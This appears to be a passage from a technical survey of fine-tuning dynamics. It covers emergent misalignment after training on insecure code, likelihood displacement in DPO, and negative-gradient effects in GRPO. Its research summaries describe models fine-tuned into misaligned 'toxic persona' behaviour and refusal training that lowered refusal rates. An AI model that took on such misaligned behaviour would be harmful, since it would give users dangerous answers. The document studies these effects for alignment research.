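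Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. Training on the same answer can move the weights in a different direction when the prompt is different, because both the residual and the tangent kernel depend on the prompt.

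They also followed the training of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. After about 40 steps, the probability of misaligned choices kept rising in models trained on insecure code, while it levelled off or fell in models trained on secure code. This steady rise looks more like many small updates in one direction than like overshooting, but only runs with smaller steps could settle this. The models' ability to write insecure code started to diverge earlier and kept improving, so stopping early wouldn't have cleanly separated that ability from the misalignment.

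#### Do the gradients overlap?

If overlapping gradients explain emergent misalignment, a step on insecure code should raise the probability of harmful answers more than a step on secure code does. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 matching secure examples with those of harmful answers from misaligned models. Their score is the chance that a random insecure example has a gradient more similar to those of the harmful answers than a random secure example does. A score of 0.5 means no difference.

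| Model | Before insecure-code training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

The score of 0.865 is striking, but the gradients before training determine the first step. In Qwen they favoured insecure code only slightly, and in Mistral they favoured secure code. Applying the first-order rule to the original models would therefore have given little warning of emergent misalignment. The comparison used compressed gradients from only the last four blocks of each network, so it may have missed overlap in earlier layers.

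The overlap after training has at least two possible explanations. Training may have linked insecure code to harmful answers, or the secure examples may be responsible. Once a model has learned to write insecure code, a step on secure code may push it back towards its old behaviour and so away from the harmful answers. The score would then rise even if insecure code had no special link with those answers, because it measures only which of two examples is more similar to them. Reddy and colleagues also found that the result depends on the model. When they compared Qwen's gradients on the code with its gradients on Mistral's harmful answers, the score was only 0.247.

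If training did create the link, the gradients must have changed considerably. That would put emergent misalignment outside the lazy regime that the spillover theorem assumes.

#### Personas and shared features

Other researchers look for an explanation in the model's activations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compares activations before and after fine-tuning with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates them into many features. A "toxic persona" feature controlled misalignment most strongly. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the feature that weakened most was associated with a helpful assistant, and adjusting it brought the misalignment score below 1%. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, report that a persona direction is causal in Qwen2.5 models.

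These interventions are stronger evidence than gradient similarity because researchers change a feature and then observe the behaviour. But the interventions do not explain why training on insecure code would strengthen a toxic persona.

Some evidence also counts against a single, general persona. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close each test prompt was to the training prompts, using the original model's activations. Closer prompts produced more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure overstates the pattern for single prompts, because they averaged groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer. Still, before fine-tuning, the models' answers showed almost no such pattern.

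This is consistent with the failure of input distance in the small models. Two inputs can be far apart as raw data but have similar activations inside the network, which tends to strengthen the link between their gradients. Prompt format also matters. Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when they asked for answers in the form of code, like those in training.

Li and colleagues then instructed the original models to act evil. On average, distance no longer predicted harmful answers, although it still did in one of the four models. They also removed a "misalignment direction" from the activations of an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the direction found in that model reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing one found in an Olmo model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%. If the two models shared a universal misalignment direction, removing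 either one should have reduced misaligned answers.

Different fine-tuning tasks do seem to share some structure in the weights. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* finds that different narrow tasks change the weights in similar directions. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), removing a small set of weights before fine-tuning reduced emergent misalignment, often even when the weights had been identified from a different harmful task. Part of the mechanism must therefore exist before fine-tuning, although it barely shows in the early gradients.

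The gradient and feature explanations are compatible. If one feature affects both insecure code and answers to ordinary questions, training that strengthens it on code can also strengthen it elsewhere. This is hard to predict from the original model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use activations from before fine-tuning to predict which questions would draw misaligned answers, but that doesn't explain why one training set causes misalignment and a closely matched one doesn't. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause as contested.

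Some of the disagreement may come from fragile measurements. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to undo misalignment almost immediately. Most of this effect came from differences in response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

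## Preference training that lowers the preferred response

In preference fine-tuning, an update can make the preferred response less likely, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. If the preferred and rejected responses are similar, the downward push on the rejected response can outweigh the upward push on the preferred one, so both become less likely. The training loss can still improve, because it depends only on the gap between their log-probabilities.

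### The DPO loss and its gradient

For a prompt x with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, DPO compares the model π with a reference model π_ref, usually a frozen copy from before preference training. It measures how much the gap between the two log-probabilities has grown:

m = [log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)] − [log π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π_ref(y⁻|x)].

The loss is

ℓ = −log σ(βm), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

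where β is a positive constant, often 0.1. A smaller β lets the gap grow further before the loss flattens out.

Write a for the gradient of log π(y⁺|x) and b for the gradient of log π(y⁻|x). The reference terms don't depend on the weights being trained, so the gradient of the loss is

∇ℓ = −β σ(−βm)(a − b).

The factor σ(−βm) is ½ at the start of training, when m is zero. It shrinks as m grows, so pairs the model already separates well have little effect on the update.

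### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what one step does to each response. A plain gradient step adds C(a − b) to the weights, where C = ηβσ(−βm). To first order, each log-probability changes by the inner product of its own gradient with this weight change:

Δ log π(y⁺|x) ≈ C(‖a‖² − a · b)

Δ log π(y⁻|x) ≈ C(a · b − ‖b‖²)

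Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement, because the change in each response depends on the other's gradient. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the gap, C‖a − b‖², which is never negative. A small step therefore widens the gap, but it can do so in three ways:

| Inner product a · b | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Below both ‖a‖² and ‖b‖² | Rises | Falls |
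| Above ‖a‖² but below ‖b‖² | Falls | Falls further |
| Above ‖b‖² but below ‖a‖² | Rises | Rises less |

The inner product can't exceed both squared lengths, since it is at most ‖a‖‖b‖.

Suppose that ‖a‖² = 4, ‖b‖² = 9, a · b = 5 and C = 0.01. The chosen log-probability changes by 0.01 × (4 − 5) = −0.01 and the rejected one by 0.01 × (5 − 9) = −0.04, so the gap between them still grows by 0.03. Halving the step size halves all three changes, so the chosen log-probability still falls by a third of the amount the gap grows.

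Training on a preference pair in effect minimizes two losses, −log π(y⁺|x) and log π(y⁻|x), with gradients −a and b. Gradients conflict when their inner product is negative. Here the inner product is −a · b, so the two losses conflict when a · b is positive. The chosen response becomes less likely only if a · b is larger than ‖a‖², the upward push from the response's own gradient. In the same way, the gradient of an example in a batch partly offsets the harm from conflicting examples.

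Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response often has the larger gradient, which makes it more likely that both log-probabilities fall. It can also be a problem if both rise, for instance when the aim is to stop a model from giving dangerous answers. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) makes a similar calculation for probabilities instead of log-probabilities, and finds that the similarity of the gradients determines the direction of the changes, while the starting probabilities determine their size.

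### The part played by shared words

A response's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. The two responses have the same tokens in the same contexts until they first differ, so the gradients of those tokens are the same in both responses and cancel in a − b.

At the first position where the chosen and rejected responses differ, raising the probability of one response's token tends to lower that of the other's. Yuan and colleagues analysed a model in which only the last layer is trainable and M tokens are equally likely. If h is the input to that layer, the inner product of the gradients of the two tokens' log-probabilities is −‖h‖²/M. Because this is negative, training makes the chosen token more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended.

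Preference training can lower the probability of the chosen response when both responses share words after the point where they differ. Suppose the responses are "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", and the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" but 0.6 after "Negative". The chosen response pushes the score for "sentiment" up by its residual of 0.1, while the rejected response pushes it down by 0.4. If each push affects both contexts equally, the score falls in both. Yuan and colleagues prove that the chosen response loses probability at every such position, assuming the model finds the shared words at least as predictable in the chosen response as in the rejected one. A longer shared ending therefore lowers the chosen response's probability further.

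They tested this by training GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were single words, the preferred answer became more likely. When both answers ended in "sentiment", the preferred answer became less likely, and its probability fell further when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for "positive" and "negative" had a negative cosine, while the gradients for words shared by both answers had positive cosines, some close to 1.

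However, the gradients Yuan and colleagues measured in the two cases with shared endings did not satisfy the condition for a fall, so by the first-order equations the probability of the chosen answer should have risen. They suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose, which would mean that curvature contributed to these falls. Repeating the training steps at half the size would have tested this.

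### Displacement on a single prompt

Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to having many training examples or many tokens per response, or to the supervised training that usually comes first. Razin and colleagues removed these complications. Their prompts asked whether the model agrees with a statement, and each answer was one token long. After one epoch of supervised training on the chosen answers, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

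| Model | Preference | Chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
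| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

The largest fall in probability, from 0.99 to 0.03, did little damage, because the tokens that gained probability included versions of "yes" in lowercase or with a leading space, which count as different tokens. The smaller fall for "Sure" was worse, because some of the probability went to answers with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues call displacement catastrophic if the responses that gain probability are much less preferable than the chosen one, and benign if they are about as good. In these experiments, the catastrophic cases arose when the chosen and rejected answers meant nearly the same thing. The results were similar without the supervised stage and with IPO, another preference loss.

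#### Why "yes" can gain from a preference for "no"

A language model turns its input into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding W, and the token's score is W · h. A DPO step on one-token answers moves h in the direction W₊ − W₋, the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected one's. The step also raises the score of any other token whose unembedding points in that direction.

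Suppose that the unembeddings are (2, 0) for "No", (3, 1) for "Never" and (−2, 0) for "Yes", and the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state h along (−1, −1), the unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never". If the step adds (−0.1, −0.1) to h and the unembeddings stay fixed, the scores change by −0.2 for "No", −0.4 for "Never" and +0.2 for "Yes". The new probabilities are about 0.75, 0.04 and 0.21. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but both have lost probability to "Yes". This happens because the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" share a large component that is larger in "Never", so subtracting "Never" from "No" gives a direction that points away from both.

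Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token's log-probability falls more, or rises less, as two terms grow. The first is the inner product W₊ · W₋, which measures how similar the unembeddings of the chosen and rejected tokens are. The second measures how strongly the other tokens' unembeddings align with W₊ − W₋, with more weight on tokens to which the model already assigns higher probability.

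This result is consistent with the theorem of Yuan and colleagues, in which the probability of a single chosen token always rises, because their theorem keeps the hidden embedding h fixed. Razin and colleagues prove the same for a fixed h, so the squeezing effect, the tendency of a downward push to favour already likely tokens, can't explain displacement in the single-token case unless h also changes.

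### Finding the pairs responsible

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every token matter as well. Razin and colleagues summarize their effect in the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖²,

where S⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions of the chosen response and S⁻ is the same sum for the rejected one. A higher score predicts more displacement. The formula has the same shape as a · b − ‖a‖², the quantity that decides whether the chosen response falls in the entanglement equations, but computing it needs only a forward pass. The exact theory weights each pair of positions by the inner product of their residuals. These weights were mostly positive in practice, so the score sets them all to one.

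To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They took 512 pairs from around each of the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles and ran DPO on each subset separately. On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement in all three models, OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. Training on pairs with low scores even made the chosen responses more likely. Results on AlpacaFarm were similar.

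Two simpler measures, edit distance and the inner product of the responses' last hidden embeddings, failed this test. Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, and earlier work had linked it to displacement.

However, the score partly reflects length. Nearly all hidden embeddings in these models have positive inner products with one another, so a long rejected response tends to raise the score. In the extreme case where every embedding is the same unit vector, a 10-token chosen response and a 20-token rejected one give a score of 10 × 20 − 10² = 100, while swapping the lengths gives 20 × 10 − 20² = −200. Some of the score's success may therefore come from separating pairs by length. To filter data, Razin and colleagues used a normalized version that divides S⁺ and S⁻ by the number of tokens in their respective responses.

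### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

The paper's most practical experiment was meant to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each unsafe prompt from a test set called SORRY-Bench, the model wrote two responses. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both or neither were refusals, a separate reward model chose the better one. Each model was then trained with DPO on 85% of its pairs.

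On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on the held-out prompts. The models became less safe even though the training was meant only to teach refusal. This differs from the loss of helpfulness that safety training often causes.

The models already refused most of these prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Training on such a pair is like training a model to prefer "No" to "Never". Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of the other, and some of that probability shifted to compliant answers. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of compliant responses.

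Razin and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Filtering.** They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalized CHES scores. This prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the rates fell again.
- **A supervised term.** Adding a loss that directly raises the chosen response's probability also prevented the drop, but it increased refusals less than filtering did.
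- **Better responses.** They trained on human-labelled responses from a varied set of models. The chosen responses became more likely and the refusal rate did not drop.

The percentile test makes it less likely that the models did better simply because filtering removes most of the data and so they trained less. Its subsets were all the same size and still gave very different results. The pairs with the lowest scores tended to have one refusal and one compliant answer, which is the contrast the training should teach.

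### Why a lower learning rate isn't a cure

Razin and colleagues analyze gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. The chosen response can lose probability even in this limit, where the loss can't overshoot. The displacement they describe is therefore first-order harm, which a lower learning rate slows but doesn't prevent.

The proof treats every hidden embedding as a separate trainable vector, but a real network computes all embeddings from shared weights. The proof also covers only the rate of change at a given moment. In a real run, overshoot can add to the harm, as may have happened in the GPT-2 experiment.

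### Harm from other preference pairs

Training on pairs with different prompts can also lower the probability of a chosen response. A small training step on pair i changes the log-probability of pair j's chosen response by about C aⱼ · (aᵢ − bᵢ), where C is positive and a and b are the gradients of the log-probabilities of a pair's chosen and rejected responses. The log-probability falls if aⱼ has a larger dot product with bᵢ than with aᵢ.

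Razin and colleagues worked out this effect for one-token answers. Another pair's contribution is proportional to hₓ · hᵤ, the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings, multiplied by

α = [1 if the pairs have the same chosen token] − [1 if j's chosen token is i's rejected token] + π(rejectedᵢ|x) − π(chosenᵢ|x),

where x is the prompt of pair j and u is the prompt of pair i. If hₓ · hᵤ is positive, a negative α lowers j's chosen token.

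Suppose j's chosen answer is "Yes", with a probability of 0.6. If pair i prefers "No" to "Yes", and the model gives "No" a probability of 0.2 on j's prompt, α is −1 + 0.6 − 0.2 = −0.6. These two pairs contradict each other. Pairs can also interfere without contradicting each other. If pair i prefers "Sure" to "No", and these have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 on j's prompt, α is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. Raising the score for "Sure" takes probability from "Yes", even though neither pair rejects "Yes".

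Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, compared separate and joint updates on 64 prompts. They first took a separate step on each preference pair, always from the same starting weights. This made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and hardly changed the likelihood of an unrelated response to the same prompt. A paraphrase of the chosen response also became more likely, although it was not in the training data. They then took one step on all the pairs together, and many of the chosen responses became less likely.

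They attribute the difference to semantic spillover, in which an update for one pair also affects responses with similar meanings in other pairs. That is plausible, but their formula for the joint step adds up the gradients of all the pairs without dividing by the number of pairs. The joint step may therefore have been much longer than the single ones, and some of the harm could be overshoot. To check, one could measure how each separate step changes every other chosen response and add up the results. If the sums matched the joint changes, the harm would be first-order rather than overshoot.

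*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that chosen responses lost probability on test data too, so displacement is not limited to training prompts. The paper links this to the two responses in a pair often having similar meanings. This similarity results from how developers build datasets such as UltraFeedback, where several language models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 picks the better and worse answers.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) represents each pair by the vector β(a − b). The inner product of two such vectors predicts whether a small step on one pair widens or narrows the gap in the other. Because much of a and b cancels, more than 90% of the vectors' entries were close to zero in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In GPT-2, interference between training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness was 11 to 35 times lower with DPO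 than with supervised fine-tuning. Lower interference helps protect the gaps but not the chosen responses, which can fall even while every gap widens.

Training a model on a second set of preferences can improve or worsen its performance on the first. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) studied four such settings with DPO and found results ranging from forgetting in both directions to positive transfer. The update directions were nearly at right angles in all four, which suggests that directly opposed average gradients were not the main cause of the forgetting. However, the measurement covers only adapter weights, and an average direction can hide conflicts between individual pairs.

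### When displacement does no harm

DPO has made many models better at following instructions, even though it often lowers the probability of the preferred responses. Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that displacement is often benign in general chat training. A question such as how to plan a week of meals has many good answers, and users lose nothing if one becomes less likely while others of the same quality become more likely.

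Some drop is also expected because log-probability, averaged over the responses that the original model would produce, can only fall when the model's probabilities change. If two responses each start at 0.5 and move to 0.6 and 0.4, the first gains 0.18 nats and the second loses 0.22, for an average loss of 0.02. Chosen responses are not a random sample, so their log-probability can still rise, but if the original model wrote them, the upward push from training has to overcome this tendency. In 2024 Rafailov and colleagues, who had introduced DPO a year earlier, used a different argument to predict that chosen responses would become less likely.

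The size of a drop in log-probability can also be misleading. If a 400-token response drops by 20 nats, that exact sequence becomes hundreds of millions of times less likely, but the average drop is only 0.05 nats per token. Sampling the model's answers gives a better idea of the damage.

Lowering the preferred response's probability is a bigger problem in mathematics, because few answers are correct and almost any lost probability goes to wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several earlier findings that DPO tends to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning. Refusal is similar, because a response that isn't a refusal may be dangerous.

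### Losses designed against displacement

DPO gives the chosen and rejected gradients equal weight. If a loss multiplies a by d⁺ and b by d⁻ instead, the changes become

Δ log π(y⁺|x) ≈ η(d⁺‖a‖² − d⁻ a · b)

Δ log π(y⁻|x) ≈ η(d⁺ a · b − d⁻‖b‖²).

A supervised term on the chosen response increases d⁺ without changing d⁻. In tests by Yuan and colleagues on summaries of Reddit posts, plain DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both responses in Mistral 7B, whereas four losses with such a term raised the chosen response's log-probability. But if d⁺ is too large, the rejected response's log-probability rises too. In the worked example, the chosen response's log-probability rises only if d⁺/d⁻ is above 5/4, and the rejected response's falls only if the ratio is below 9/5.

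Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, call this range the disentanglement band. For a positive cosine ρ between a and b, the band is

ρ‖b‖/‖a‖ ≤ d⁺/d⁻ ≤ ‖b‖/(ρ‖a‖).

On a logarithmic scale, the band's width is 2|log ρ|, which shrinks to zero as the two gradients become parallel. If the network does not distinguish between two responses, no reweighting can separate them. In the example, DPO's ratio of 1 lies below the band.

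Chen and colleagues' method, reward calibration, adjusts the weights d⁺ and d⁻ during training so that the ratio d⁺/d⁻ stays near ‖b‖/‖a‖, the middle of the band. Yuan and colleagues had proposed the same ratio in 2024, by dividing each gradient by its own length. In the example, reward calibration brings the ratio to 1.5 by multiplying d⁺ by √1.5 and dividing d⁻ by the same number. The chosen response then gains about 0.008 and the rejected one loses 0.012. Unlike a smaller learning rate, this rescaling changes the direction of the update, but the gap grows more slowly, by 0.020 per step instead of 0.030.

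The band applies to one pair at a time. Chen and colleagues trained on batches of 32, so the other pairs in the batch could still lower the probability of a chosen response. To save time, they estimated the gradient lengths from the output layer or the last adapters and smoothed the ratio over many steps. On Mistral-7B, this added less than half an hour to an 11-hour run.

Calibration moved the training of several losses into or towards the band in Pythia and Mistral models, and the chosen responses usually stopped falling after an early phase. The effect on benchmark scores varied a lot:

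| Model and loss | Average score before | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 |
| Mistral-7B, DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 44.80 | 45.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DDRO | 45.25 | 45.20 |

DDRO weights the two responses separately, and SimPO divides each log-probability by the response's length. The two large gains from calibration come from runs that had failed badly. Before calibration, the DPO and DDRO versions of Mistral had identical scores on three benchmarks, two of them close to chance. This looks more like a collapse than ordinary displacement. Calibration made little difference where the original run was sound, so stopping displacement doesn't reliably make a model more capable.

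*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) combines three terms in one loss. The first raises the chosen response's probability directly. The second penalizes very low probabilities for the rejected response's tokens, because a rejected answer can still contain correct grammar and sound reasoning. The third widens the gap between the two responses' probabilities until it reaches a fixed size.

| Model | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, SLIME | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SLIME |
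|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 4.92 | 5.49 | 11.1 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.30 | 5.93 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 5.15 | 6.15 | 11.8 | 13.1 |

SLIME did better on all three models in MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, but in Arena-Hard, another such test, the differences were about as large as the margins of error. Removing the term for the chosen response lowered Gemma's MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, more than removing any other part. That fits the idea that displacement was hurting performance, but Afanasyev and Iov report only benchmark scores, not the probabilities of the chosen responses, and extra supervised training could help for other reasons.

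Other proposals change different parts of the method:

- *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces DPO's measure of distance from the reference model. The result is a single-term loss with no extra setting to tune.
- *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) projects the update onto a direction that raises the average log-probability of the chosen responses and doesn't raise that of the rejected ones. The guarantee covers a small step and the average, so a single chosen response can still fall. It also found that some earlier remedies became unstable with about 100,000 examples and several epochs.
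- *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) disputes the need to discard difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, uses them for supervised training, and on LLaMA-3-8B it scored higher than two losses with an added term for the chosen response.

### Whether newer models still show it

Plain DPO still lowers the probability of chosen responses in recent tests. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses can fall in Pythia-410M while the gap between them widens, and Chen and colleagues often saw the same in Pythia-2.8B. These are older models, and neither result shows how strong the effect is in the largest current ones.

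Reports of displacement also don't all use the same definition. *ACPO* (2026) describes it in models that handle images and text. Under plain DPO, the reward for the chosen response rose, then fell to about +2, while the reward for the rejected one fell to −25. If this reward is, as usual, β times the change in log-probability from the reference model, the chosen response was still more likely than before training. Razin and colleagues' definition would not count this as displacement, because it compares the end of training with the start.

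Newer losses can largely prevent the drop in the chosen response's probability. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a supervised term kept the drop small, although the study didn't test training without it. The paper also cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. A loss that protects the chosen response is therefore most useful where that response matters, as with refusals or correct solutions, and may not improve general chat.

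## What pushing one response down does to the others

Preference training and reinforcement learning both include updates that make an answer less likely. Such an update follows a negative gradient, meaning it reverses the step that would train the model on that answer. The total probability of the other answers rises by the amount the penalised answer loses, but the gain is uneven, and some of them may also become less likely.

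### The squeezing effect

Suppose a model chooses between a few one-token answers and only its output layer is trainable. Write pᵢ for the probability of answer i. Training on an answer y subtracts a multiple of the residual from the scores, so a penalty on y adds it:

- The score of y changes by −s(1 − p_y).
- The score of every other answer i changes by +s pᵢ.

Here s is the learning rate times the squared length of the layer's input. Every other score rises, but the likeliest answers' scores rise most. After the softmax turns the scores back into probabilities, the change for any answer other than y is, to first order,

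Δ log pᵢ ≈ s(pᵢ + p_y − Σ pₖ²),

where the sum runs over all answers, including y. An answer therefore gains only if its own probability plus that of the penalised answer exceeds Σ pₖ². When one answer dominates, this sum is large and most other answers fall below it. A small p_y makes it harder still for them to gain.

This example has four answers with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, so Σ pₖ² is 0.435. The table shows the exact result of one penalty with s = 1.

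| Answer | Before | After penalising D | After penalising A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.708 | 0.454 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.208 | 0.362 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.072 | 0.125 |
| D | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.059 |

Penalising D lowers the probability of B by more than it lowers that of D, and A gains all the probability that the other three lose. The penalty therefore helps if A is the right answer but does harm if B is, even though D is wrong in both cases. B still falls with a smaller step, to 0.246 at s = 0.1. Penalising A instead of D raises the probability of all the others.

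Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that, at any step size, the penalised answer loses probability and the most likely of the other answers gains it. They also tested this on an artificial classifier with 50 classes, several of them fairly likely. Penalising the most likely class mostly raised the probabilities of the other likely classes. Penalising a class with a probability of about 0.00001 lowered the probability of every class except the most likely one.

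In DPO on single-token answers, the upward push on the chosen answer cancels the effect that penalizing the rejected answer has on any third token's score. Once two longer responses diverge, the model predicts their tokens in different contexts, so the cancellation is no longer exact.

### Squeezing in language models

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They ran DPO on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. The chosen responses, the rejected ones, paraphrases of both and unrelated sentences all became less likely.

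Ren and Sutherland looked for the missing probability by recording the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at every position in each chosen response. Over eight epochs, the total per response rose from −113 to −63. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves by less, from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and they suggest that such sharp predictions help explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

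The rising total shows that predictions became sharper, but the penalties may not be the only cause. Longer supervised training before DPO makes predictions more peaked and the rejected responses relatively less likely. In runs with this longer training, the probabilities of the tracked responses fell faster during DPO, which adds some support for the squeezing explanation.

Their remedy is to include the rejected responses in the supervised stage, which seems perverse at first. It makes those responses likely before DPO penalises them, so the penalty acts more like the one on A than the one on D. They tested it on Qwen1.5-1.8B, with two AI judges comparing its answers with those of the ordinary pipeline:

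| DPO epochs | Win rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Win rate, Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Compared with the ordinary pipeline, the altered model was slightly worse before DPO and better after it, so the extra supervised data alone probably doesn't explain the gain. Its favourite-token total also ended lower. However, these results come from one small model and one dataset, and the size of the benefit varies by judge.

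### How GRPO penalises wrong answers

GRPO compares the rewards rᵢ of a group of G answers to the same prompt. The advantage of answer i is

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token of the answer gets this same advantage. The first update after sampling follows the sum of Âᵢ ∇ log π over all tokens, divided by the number of tokens. Later updates on the same answers also use clipping, which stops the push on a token once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction.

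If right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and a fraction p of the group is right, the advantages are √((1 − p)/p) for right answers and −√(p/(1 − p)) for wrong ones. With two right answers out of eight, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. With six right, each right answer gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the prompt gives no training signal.

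A wrong answer often contains correct steps, and GRPO penalises those too. In the group with two right answers, suppose one right answer and four wrong ones begin with step X, while the other right answer and two wrong ones begin with step Y. The advantages add up to 1.73 − 4 × 0.58 = −0.58 for X and +0.58 for Y. The first step of the right answer that began with X therefore becomes less likely, however small the learning rate is.

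That loss may be beneficial, since X led to a right answer one time in five and Y one time in three. But if X is a sound step and the errors in the four wrong answers came later, the penalty also applies to tokens that didn't cause those errors.

### Lazy likelihood displacement

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how often this holds right answers back. They define lazy likelihood displacement as a case where training improves the objective but

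log π_after(y⁺|x) < log π_before(y⁺|x) + ε,

where y⁺ is a right answer and ε is zero or a small positive number. Unlike likelihood displacement in DPO, the definition also includes right answers that become only slightly more likely.

The experiment tested each question separately, always starting from the same weights. Each test sampled eight answers, took one GRPO step and measured the average change in the log-probability of the right answers. In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, right answers became less likely on a significant share of questions. In two Qwen models, the likelihood of right answers rose very little on many questions.

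They then repeated the step with the negative advantages set to zero. On many questions the right answers now gained several times as much, so the penalties had been reducing their gains. With one of the Qwen models, though, the right answers to some questions gained more with the penalties than without them.

The worst-affected questions had wrong answers that were nearly right. One question was how many odd primes are below 30. A wrong answer listed the primes correctly, then left 29 out of the final set and counted eight instead of nine.

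To penalise such steps less, Deng and colleagues score each token of a wrong answer by how much penalising it would lower the probability of the right answers. The score is the last-layer gradient test from earlier, summed over all tokens of the right answers. Their method, NTHR, then reduces the penalty on tokens that score above a threshold. In the example, these included "odd", "prime" and "intersection".

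Removing the penalty from these tokens improved the one-step change in every question tested. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only modestly, which is good evidence that the score finds the right ones. The effect on accuracy, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, was smaller:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 27.0 | 28.5 |
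| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.1 | 41.9 |
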